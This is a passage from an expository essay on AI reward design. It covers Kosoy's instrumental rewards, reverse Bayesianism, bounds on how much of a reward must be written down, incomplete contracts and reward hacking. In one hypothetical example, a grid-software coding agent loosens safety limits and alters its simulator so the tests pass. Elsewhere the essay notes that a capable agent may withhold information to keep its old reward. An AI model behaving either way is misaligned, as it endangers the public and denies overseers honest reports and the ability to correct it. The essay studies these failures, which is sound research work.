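The reward is known, and no mistake is permanent because the agent can always press the other button, but the agent still cannot learn which button is right. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that knew the right button would earn ½ + 9 = 9.5. If the two wirings are equally likely, an agent that doesn't know earns 5 on average under any policy, however long it explores.

The reward function is perfect here because maximising it is right under either wiring. But the example undermines the circularity argument's assumption that exploration would supply the missing facts if it could begin.

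Kosoy's remedy is to let a reward depend only on the *instrumental state*, which is the full set of predictions about how likely each observation is after every possible course of action. Two situations with the same predictions must therefore have the same reward. A state that is equivalent to a lottery between two others must also be worth the corresponding average. A reward of this kind cannot depend on whether the room without a thermometer is warm or cold.

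Kosoy proves that for every reward that meets these conditions and a technical requirement of continuity, there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. The estimate is for the state in which the experiment began, which the experiment may destroy. In one example, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the result but also makes the machinery ruin it. The agent can open the shutter occasionally to learn which movements work, but it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time to end up with any paperclips.

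Kosoy also proves a learning guarantee for a simpler setting, in which the agent sees which state it is in but may not know what that state is worth. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. It can find out by weighing one of each. As the discount factor approaches 1, such an agent does almost as well as one that knew the environment from the start, if its experiments are short enough on average and no mistake is irreversible. More recently, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies how agents can generalise from states where they can observe the reward to states where they cannot.

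The restriction excludes some reasonable goals. Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, everything that might follow is the same instrumental state, whether or not the person lives. A reward on instrumental states must therefore be the same after a sacrifice that saves the person as after one that doesn't. Kosoy's suggested fixes include an outside adviser who knows about such situations, but the essay leaves the details to future work.

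An instrumental reward has a meaning in every ontology, so it never needs de Blanc's translation. But a designer who thinks in terms of rooms and patients must still convert their wishes into an instrumental reward. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy considers choosing the simplest extension of the designer's original reward, or the one that changes least from state to state, and notes that the second rule often allows several answers. Kosoy also sees no reason why de Blanc's method should produce a reward that meets the conditions. The designer therefore still faces an arbitrary choice like the one in the corridor, but earlier, when writing the reward.

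### What a discovery leaves undecided

All these methods try to set the value of new things before anyone discovers them. Being rational in the ordinary Bayesian sense does not determine how a person's preferences should change after a discovery, because Bayesian learning only rules out possibilities the person had already considered.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) studies what happens when the list of possible states grows. In this theory, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it from four to eight.

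People can also discover a new link between an act and a consequence they already know. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors already knew how bad yellow fever was, but not that the bowls helped spread it. The missing fact was about how the world moves from one state to another, so a reward for healthy patients would have needed no revision. Syphilis, however, was a new consequence for Europeans after the voyages to America, and they had to form a view of it.

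Karni and Vierø assume that people obey the usual axioms of expected utility before and after a discovery. They also assume that a discovery does not change how people rank gambles over the consequences they already knew, or how they choose between acts that differ only in the old states. They prove that the old utilities then carry over and the old states keep their relative probabilities. If two states had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a person gives the newly discovered states a total of 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still in a ratio of three to two.

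This is partly good news for a designer, since a discovery need not force them to start again. But the theorem does not determine the probability of the new states or the utility of the new consequence. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory does not determine a person's initial probabilities either. The missing utility matters more for reward design, because it is the number the designer has to write.

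The conditions are also open to question. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) treats the rule about probabilities as a special case, because a discovery can also be evidence about old possibilities. For instance, a designer who learns that the burner leaks may also come to doubt the electrician's wiring. An opponent may also reveal a new possibility for strategic reasons, a complication that *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) discusses.

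The theory covers adding consequences to the list but not splitting those already on it, which is a more serious gap for rewards. When the designer learns that "warm" covered both safe rooms and rooms full of gas, there is no single old utility to carry over.

A designer who expects surprises can at least assign them a utility in advance. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome called "none of the above", whose utility represents the person's fear of the unknown or excitement about it. They give the example of choosing between an old medicine whose effects are well known and a new one that may have unforeseen side effects. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails, so it is worth 0.7. The new one succeeds 80% of the time, fails 10% of the time and has some unknown effect the remaining 10%. If the unknown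 effect is worth u, the new medicine is worth 0.8 + 0.1u, so it is the better choice whenever u is above −1. The theory allows any value of u, so a cautious person who chooses the old medicine and a bold one who chooses the new can both be rational.

A reward function could include a catch-all term, such as a penalty for anything not on the designer's list. If the agent could recognise unlisted things, the function would then give every outcome a number. But it would give the same number to an unlisted cure for cancer as to an unlisted disease, so it still would not be perfect.

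### Preferences about things nobody has met

Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer's preferences already exist and only need writing down. This is plausible for many new things. Someone who has never thought about leaking burners will still object to one, because they already care about being able to breathe. Anyone would have disliked syphilis from an accurate description alone. In such cases, people are already familiar with the properties that make the new outcome good or bad.

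The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that description is sometimes not enough. A person who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like for them, and the experience may also change what they want. Paul concludes that they cannot make the choice in the standard way, by imagining each outcome and giving it a value. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can treat their future utility as another uncertain quantity and estimate it from the experience of others who made the same choice.

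Pettigrew's reply works well for parenthood, since there are millions of parents to ask. It helps less with an outcome that nobody has experienced, where the designer can only reason from similar cases. The reply also works only if there is a definite future utility to estimate. If a person's view would depend on which new things they met first, or on who introduced those things, there may be several possible true rewards and no fact yet about which one is theirs. The designer could write "whatever I would approve of after experiencing it", but the agent would have to work out which of the possible later judgments the instruction refers to.

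## How much would have to be written down to cover every possible environment?

A designer who cannot find out which environment is the real one could try to write a reward function that suits all of them. The number of bits needed to write it down measures how much the designer's ignorance matters. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) If a few pages of text would cover every possible environment, the ignorance hardly matters. But nobody will ever write a reward function that takes more storage than exists, even though a perfect one may be possible in principle.

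In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the designer must write down. In their model, the designer writes the proxy reward without knowing the environment, and a fully informed agent then maximises it. Rewards depend only on the outcome, which may be a whole history, and true rewards lie between −1 and 1.

### Useless, harmless and catastrophic

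The theorem does not require a perfect proxy, only one that avoids catastrophe. To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two reference points.

The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward that a policy can get if it is chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but does little harm.

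The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about the designer's preferences. For example, if an untrained network turns an extremely capable robot's camera images into rewards, the robot will rearrange the world to produce whichever images happen to score highest, and the result will probably be bad for people.

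In the situations of interest, the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. A safety threshold lies between the two, and performance below it counts as catastrophic. A later paper by Marklund and colleagues, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, replaces the upper reference point with the value of deploying no agent, and the lower one with the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to anyone's preferences. A robot that breaks a vase is only slightly worse than no robot, so this is not a catastrophe.

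One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages few and for software that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a large blackout, whereas an agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted. The designer could patch this failure after noticing it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

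### Why the cost multiplies

Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues states that a proxy that reaches the safety threshold must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest attainability of any outcome, averaged over the possible environments. D is a measure of how far the safety threshold V is from a background value b, which is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation:

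D = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a background value of 0.001, D is about 4.48 − 0.50, or roughly 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, which is half a megabyte.

A simple case shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the safe ones follow no pattern. Somebody deals the outcomes at random into a million groups and picks one group at random. Only the outcomes in that group can be reached in the real environment.

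The agent will bring about the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. To average 0.5, the proxy must rank a safe outcome highest in about half of the groups. Picking out a safe outcome takes about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. Doing this for half of the groups takes an average of 5 bits per group, which falls to 4 because it doesn't matter which half. What the designer writes about one group doesn't help with another, so the designer must write about 4 million bits to cover the million groups.

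The designer does not know the groups, so the proxy has to work as a contingency plan, a ranked list of safe outcomes that the agent goes down until it finds one it can attain. A list of about 693,000 safe outcomes has an even chance of containing an attainable one. At 10 bits per outcome, the list takes about 7 million bits, so the theorem's limit of 4 million bits is not far below what a simple list needs.

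A list of 5 million safe outcomes would fail only 0.7% of the time. But this example has infinitely many outcomes, so no finite list is certain to contain an attainable one. A reward that is perfect in every environment would need infinitely many bits, which is impossible. The impossibility comes from not knowing the environment, since a designer who knew the right group could name a safe outcome in it with about 10 bits. It also depends on the assumption that safe outcomes follow no pattern.

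For the weaker goal of avoiding catastrophe, the cost may be large or small. The table gives the minimum for a threshold of 0.5.

| Highest attainability | Background value 0.001 | Background value 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 bytes | 112 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Lowering the background value by a factor of 1,000 only about doubles the amount that must be written down, but lowering attainability by the same factor multiplies it by 1,000. Half a megabyte is about the length of a novel, which a team could write. If the designer answered yes-or-no questions that someone else had chosen, each answer would give at most one bit, so the same information would take at least 4 million answers.

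Marklund and colleagues expect a real specification to be far longer. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, an outcome includes every future prompt, piece of data and log. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be too much for anyone to write.

These figures are guesses, and the terabyte estimates are open to doubt. The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one in full. If one possible history in 1,000 were safe, 10 bits would be enough to pick one out, even if describing each history took a terabyte. For D to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the background value would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe histories may be this rare, since a random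 string of symbols almost never describes a working company. But a designer would exclude random strings with a general rule instead of listing them, and the theorem assumes no general rule can help.

### Preferences usually have a pattern

Theorem 1 requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. Real preferences rarely meet this condition. Over 100 steps, the heated room has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories of warm and cold, far too many to list, but the rule "1 for each warm step" gives the right reward for all of them.

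Theorem 2 allows for some generalisation by grouping outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The limit is again D / p, but p is now the highest attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring about at least one outcome in it.

How much this lowers the limit depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable together. Suppose each cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If these chances are independent, a cell has about a 63% chance of containing an attainable outcome, and the limit drops from 4 million bits to about 6 bits. If the outcomes in a cell are always attainable or unattainable together, the limit stays at 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues find it natural to expect something close to the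 second case in a deterministic environment, and conclude that generalisation probably will not solve the problem.

This expectation is reasonable for some facts. If a certain molecule doesn't cure cancer, no history in which it does is attainable. The expectation is less reasonable for details that the agent doesn't control. Two histories of a coding agent may differ only in how a user words a prompt, and a history with wording the user doesn't use is unattainable. But the cell "the software keeps working, however users word their prompts" may be attainable in almost every environment. A designer who can describe such cells needs a much shorter contingency plan.

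Both theorems also assume that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Marklund and colleagues themselves give reasons why the existing world contains information about what people want. People have changed the world to suit themselves, and still do. They also evolved in it, so they need things it already contained, such as oxygen.

These facts suggest that a reward for keeping things roughly as they are might do fairly well without any information from the designer. Under the theorems' assumptions, it could do no better than any other uninformed reward. If it did well in reality, the primordial value would be higher and closer to the contemporary value. Such a reward still has the problems of the earlier default rules, including the one that led a robot to break a toy train to stop it from moving.

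The theorems cover only rewards for outcomes. A developer can instead judge an agent's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. An agent can usually take an approved action whatever the environment turns out to be, so such an objective doesn't need a long list of alternative outcomes. But it gives up much of the benefit of using a reward. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, whereas demonstrating a cure requires already knowing one.

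### Limiting the agent

Another assumption is that the agent knows the whole environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a limited agent. The theorem gives equal probabilities to the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the preferences, then multiplies each probability by e^(λ × the policy's expected proxy reward) and rescales them to add up to 1. The number λ measures how hard the agent optimises. When λ is 0, the agent ignores the proxy.

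The theorem is that for any budget of bits, however small, some proxy within the budget, combined with some λ above 0, does better on average than the contemporary value. This is because a proxy with even a weak connection to the true reward shifts probability towards better policies, at least for the first small increase in λ. The theorem's main condition, besides a finite number of policies and outcomes, is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

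Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good in advance. In the real environment, 500 of them have a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 1, and 499 have 0 for both. The last one exploits the proxy, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of choosing the exploit | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.46 |
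| 1 | 92% | −0.87 |

A little optimisation helps, but by λ = 0.5 the agent does worse than if it ignored the proxy. The theorem proves that a good λ exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. In this example, the best value depends on how many exploits there are and how highly the proxy scores them, which are facts about the environment that the designer doesn't know. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its earlier version or stopping training early.

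### Is complete specification impossible for a simpler reason?

Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that no specification of harm can be complete, however long it is. The true classification, O, labels every state as harmful or not. Its entropy, H(O), is the average number of bits needed to state it, and I(O; I) is the number of those bits that a specification I contains. Young's theorem states that I(O; I) is less than H(O) whenever the truth about harm is external to the specification.

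No specification is complete, because the truth is external and contains information that the specification lacks.

The first of these steps assumes what the proof is supposed to show. A phone number in an address book is external to a slip of paper, but somebody can copy every digit onto the slip. Similarly, if the only harm in the heated room is cold, "cold is harmful and warm is not" is a complete specification. If "external" means "not fully captured", the theorem is true by definition, but it doesn't show that harm is external in this sense. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

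Young says people can test the theory by measuring both quantities, and imagines 1,000 medical triage cases in which H(O) is 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4. This gap would show that that system is incomplete, but not that every system must be. Young also proposes testing the weaker inequality I(O; I) ≤ H(O), which is always true and allows a complete specification.

Young makes a better point about ambiguity, measured as "semantic entropy". If half of all people count emotional distress as harm and half do not, the word "harm" carries one bit of ambiguity. A designer with a settled view can remove that ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. In another of Young's triage examples, an AI system must choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and one person with severe injuries. A designer with no settled view of this case has no true reward for it yet, so there is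 nothing for a specification to match. This can be a serious obstacle, but it is unrelated to how much information a specification can hold, and the proof does not establish the impossibility claimed in the paper's subtitle.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. A *complete contingent contract* would set out what someone earns for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this to a perfect reward function and argue that both are routinely impossible to write. In their example, someone agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract looks complete, but the parties do not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

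Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that contracts and rewards have gaps for similar reasons. The writer may fail to think of a circumstance, or may decide that covering it would take too much effort. A contract may also leave out something that no court could check, much as a designer may leave out something that no known method can train an agent to do. Sometimes the writer leaves a gap on purpose, to settle the matter later when they expect to know more. The circularity argument is about missing facts, so a gap left only to save effort does not support it.

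More recently, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applied the comparison to language models, arguing that a complete contract would need the best reward for every pair of input and output, and that there are too many possible outputs to go through. However, the number of pairs alone does not settle whether this is possible, because a neural network can assign a reward to every pair without anyone listing them, though many of those rewards may be wrong.

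Contracts work despite their gaps partly because they rely on things outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying a person for each box they carry across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the person walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The person knows that courts and customs supply an implied term against breaking things, but a robot with the same written reward has no implied terms to rely on.

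Writing every relevant term into the reward would be as hard as writing a complete contract, because the terms depend on the situation. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody may care whether it breaks a vase on the way. If the patients consider the vase sacred, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an agent must be able to consult norms outside its reward function. The designer would then write down only a small part of the information the agent needs, and the agent would get the rest from elsewhere.

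In economics, as in Theorem 3, a weaker incentive can produce a better result when the measure has to leave something out. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore work better, even though the scores are easy to measure.

### Agreeing on the value before knowing the thing

A contract may be able to cope with unforeseen circumstances without describing them. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that signs a long contract with a neighbouring coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to say in advance which ones will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the important one, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver high-ash coal.

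Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, prove that a contract need not be any worse because the parties cannot describe in advance the physical circumstances that will determine their payoffs. If they can assign probabilities to the payoffs themselves, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later. The theorem also requires that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and that the best contract would treat two situations alike if they differ only in ways that affect nobody's payoffs.

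The main difficulty is getting people to report their payoffs honestly. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a procedure for a seller who will develop a product that neither the seller nor the buyer can describe yet. Once the product exists, the buyer announces how much it is worth to them, and the seller announces how much it costs to make. The price rises with both numbers, so the buyer is tempted to understate the value.

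Suppose the product is worth 100 to the buyer, who claims it is worth 60. The seller can challenge this claim, and the buyer must then immediately pay a fine. The seller then offers the buyer a choice between buying the product for 80 and not trading. A buyer who valued it at 60 would refuse to trade, but this buyer gains 20 by accepting, which exposes the lie. If the buyer had told the truth, the challenge would fail and the seller would pay a fine twice as large. Each side therefore does best by being honest, and the court never needs to know in advance what the product will be.

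A designer could try something similar by writing, "The reward is whatever I judge the outcome to be worth, from −1 to 1." This rule is complete before the agent starts exploring, even if the designer knows nothing about what it will find. It also avoids some of the economists' problems, since a designer has little reason to lie to their own agent about what an outcome is worth.

But the theorem assumes that both parties learn the true situation afterwards. A designer may misjudge an outcome, especially if the agent can influence what the designer sees, and a judgment may come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. The agent must also predict the designer's judgments in order to plan. Maskin admits that real people may not be able to foresee even the probabilities of payoffs.

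Other economists replied that the commitment not to renegotiate is unrealistic. In the example, the seller's fine for a failed challenge must go to a third party, because otherwise the buyer would have a reason to make a valid challenge fail. But just before the fine is paid, the buyer and seller would both gain by agreeing to split the money instead, which again gives the buyer a reason to make a valid challenge fail. Hart and Moore's *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) developed a rigorous model of incomplete contracts. *Complexity and Renegotiation* (1999) considers n possible trades, only one of which will turn out to be efficient. If the parties can always renegotiate, then as n grows, the result of any long-term contract approaches that of having no useful contract.

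Maskin answers that a gamble can replace the fine. If the seller dislikes risk, an equal chance of winning or losing a large sum punishes the seller but gives the buyer nothing on average. Hart accepts that the results in favour of incomplete contracts need strong assumptions, including that neither party minds risk, and says he is not comfortable with them. He also says that, 18 years after Maskin and Tirole published their procedure, he knows of no real contract that uses one like it. Hart attributes this to people not being fully rational. For reward design, this disagreement suggests that a good rule can be logically possible despite unforeseen circumstances, but that people may not manage to use one.

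Hart's practical alternative is to settle who decides when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. The power plant can buy the mine in advance and, as its owner, order coal with less ash when the need becomes clear. A designer can similarly keep the right to change the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this right may be hard to use with a sufficiently capable agent, which may withhold information to keep its old reward if it expects a new one.

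## Would a nearly perfect reward function be enough?

A designer who cannot write a perfect reward function might settle for one with small errors. If small errors did little harm, the circularity argument would matter much less, because its first premise would require more accuracy than anyone needs.

A small error in the reward function is safe if it is small at every possible step. Suppose the written reward for each step is within ε of the true reward. With a discount factor γ, a policy's written total and true total then differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). At worst, the agent picks a policy whose written total is too high by this amount over the best policy, whose written total is too low by the same amount, so it earns at most 2ε/(1 − γ) less than it could have. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2, in a room where the best policy earns 9. This limit holds for any transition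 probabilities, so a designer can rely on it without exploring the room.

But this guarantee covers only rewards that are nearly right everywhere. A reward that scores a warm room full of gas the same as any other warm room has a large error in that one case, even if it is exactly right everywhere else. Rewards that look nearly perfect in practice often have such errors, because people judge them by average accuracy or by the features they include.

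### A small average error

Suppose engineers train a reward model for the heated room on 10,000 records of single steps. A third switch turns on a faulty heater, which always warms the room and fills it with gas. Somebody pressed this switch once, so one record shows a warm room full of gas. The designer would give that room −1, but the model gives it 1, an error of 2. The model scores the other 9,999 records correctly, so its average error is 2/10,000, or 0.0002.

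An agent that maximises the learned reward will always press the third switch, because that earns a learned reward of 1 per step and the red switch earns only 0.9. By the designer's standard, the agent gets −1 per step instead of the 0.9 it would get from the red switch. The error was rare in the records because people rarely pressed the third switch, but the agent presses it at every step.

Fluri and colleagues (2025) have developed a theory of the dangers of optimising learned rewards. According to Marklund and colleagues, Fluri's group measures performance by *normalised regret*, which is the agent's shortfall from the best possible value, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible values. Here the best value is 0.9 per step and the agent gets the worst, −1, so its normalised regret is 100%, the maximum.

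The records would give some protection if they covered every outcome well enough. Suppose each outcome makes up at least a share m of the records, and the average error is e. The errors on all the outcomes then add up to at most e/m, so the agent can lose at most e/m on any one step. In the example, m is 0.0001 and e/m is 2, which gives no protection. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 per step, the engineers would need an average error below 0.00001. If nobody had ever pressed the third switch, even an average error of zero would not guarantee any limit on the loss.

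More even coverage in the data would help, but the engineers would have to know which outcomes the agent could bring about, or try the switches to find out. A low average error is therefore evidence that the reward function is accurate when the environment is used as the data collectors used it, but a maximising agent may use it very differently.

High regret does not always mean harm, though. Marklund and colleagues point out that regret compares an agent with the best possible one, so it cannot separate beneficial results from detrimental ones. An agent with 50% regret may still be much better than no agent. In this example the agent does harm, since an unheated room is worth 0 and a room full of gas is worth −1.

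### Leaving out something valuable

A reward may also be correct about everything it includes but omit something else the designer values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when such an omission is harmful. In its model, a person values L features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

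Their first theorem is that if the robot's changes settle down to a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy, and get a higher score.

One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard, and quality and diversity are in between. The designer includes only revenue and quality in the proxy.

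Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below 0. If the system raises the first pair together and lowers the second pair together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, increasing the incomplete proxy also increases the true value, from 16 to its maximum of 20. After that, each gain in the proxy removes more true value than it adds, and the true value ends below 16.

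The loss here is limited because no feature can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the robot will eventually make things arbitrarily bad. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if the features' benefits and resource requirements each add up, the resources needed for an extra unit never become negligible, and the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows. Further gains in one feature then add less and less benefit, while losses in another continue to do harm.

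Leaving a feature out of the reward function can also be harmless. Suppose each unit of feature a is worth 2, each unit of feature b is worth 1, and both use the same resources. A robot rewarded only for a will convert b into a until b reaches its minimum, but the designer gains 1 from each unit converted. The same omission could be disastrous in a different environment, because its effect depends on which features compete for resources and how low each can fall, as well as on the designer's values.

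Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that an incomplete proxy can be safe for small changes if it includes the features that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources and the robot wastes no resources. In the example, revenue and quality are those features until all four features reach 5, at which point the designer should stop the system or change the proxy. If the robot could hold every omitted feature constant, a proxy with the right trade-offs among the others would be exactly correct, but it is hard to make a robot preserve a long list of features that nobody has given it.

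### Why almost every proxy can mislead

So far, the agent has maximized its reward. Real training moves through a series of policies and may stop at any of them, so a designer might want a stronger assurance that switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally even when the designer prefers one.

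In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and the designer values all the rooms equally. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no set of rooms has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another set. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together, while the designer prefers the two rooms.

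Even the unhackable proxy here is not perfect in the sense used so far, because a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom but leaves the kitchen dirty gets the full proxy reward. Unhackability only ensures that earning more proxy reward never makes the house dirtier overall.

This modest assurance no longer holds once the agent can choose at random. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and a policy can produce them with any probabilities that add up to 1. Each policy is a point in a triangle with A, B and C at the corners. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If the agent can use only the corners, the proxy is unhackable, because it ranks B and C equally but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

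Inside the triangle, policies with the same true reward lie on parallel lines. Policies with the same proxy reward lie on a second set of parallel lines, which run in a different direction, parallel to side BC. Where a line from one set crosses a line from the other, the agent can always raise the proxy and lower the true reward by moving slightly. For example, moving from B to a policy that gives A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6 raises the proxy from 0 to 0.4 but lowers the true reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

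There are only two ways to avoid this. The lines can coincide and rise in the same direction, so the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically. Or one of the two functions can be constant, so it gives every policy the same value and the proxy is useless.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same is true in every finite environment. They replace the triangle with a space whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which a policy takes each action in each state. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so policies of equal value again lie on flat surfaces. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because even a small patch of the space contains crossings. Limiting it to nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either.

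The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those with no randomness. There is then always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into another that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the first reversal, two policies must tie, and the reward at that point is unhackable.

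This theorem holds even for a designer who knows every transition probability, so it is not evidence for the circularity argument. But the environment does determine which rewards are equivalent. In the original heated room, the total for warmth is always 2 plus 0.7 times the total for pressing red, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. After the electrician swaps the wires, the total for warmth is 9 minus 0.7 times the total for pressing red, so the two rewards rank policies in opposite order.

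Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating it before deployment. But they acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies, however unlikely the agent is to move from one to the other. In the triangle, an agent that fully maximises the hackable proxy still ends at A, the best outcome. For an agent that learned to wash dishes, the proxy might rank a policy that solves climate change too low, but this error would do no harm because the agent would never come across that policy.

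A less demanding definition compares the agent with an acceptable existing policy, such as typical human driving. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as hackable if it correlates with the true reward under this base policy, but a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy in the triangle gives each outcome a one-in-three chance, its true value is 0.5. Maximising the proxy raises this to 1, so the proxy is no longer hackable under this definition.

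The reward model for the heated room still fails this test. If the 10,000 records include plenty of both warm and cold rooms, its scores correlate with the true rewards at above 0.99, yet maximising them fills the room with gas. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a method for correcting proxies can rule out this weaker kind of hackability. Skalse and colleagues' theorem doesn't forbid ruling it out. Doing at least as well as a known policy is a realistic aim for an imperfect reward, though it falls well short of perfection.

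### Errors that help a learner

Some mistakes in a reward do no harm at all during training, and a few improve the result. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study *policy gradient* methods, the main way of training language models by reinforcement learning. These methods raise the probability of outputs that earn more than the model's current average. In the simplest case they analyse, the push that an output y receives is

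π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the average reward. An output that the model already produces often gets a strong push even if it is only fairly good.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards an output is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best output and 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, for the mediocre one, so training mainly makes the mediocre output more likely. Once the model produces that output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and progress nearly stops.

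If the designer wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, its push becomes slightly negative and the model moves towards the best output. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be as long as one likes, if the best output is rare enough at the start. They sort errors as follows:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output scored above the best one | Harmful | Training can end at the bad output |
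| Common bad output given a middling score | Harmful | Training can stall there |
| Wrong score that is still below the starting average | Benign, unless the output is the best one | The output generally doesn't attract probability |
| Wrong score for a very improbable output | Benign | The output has little influence on training |
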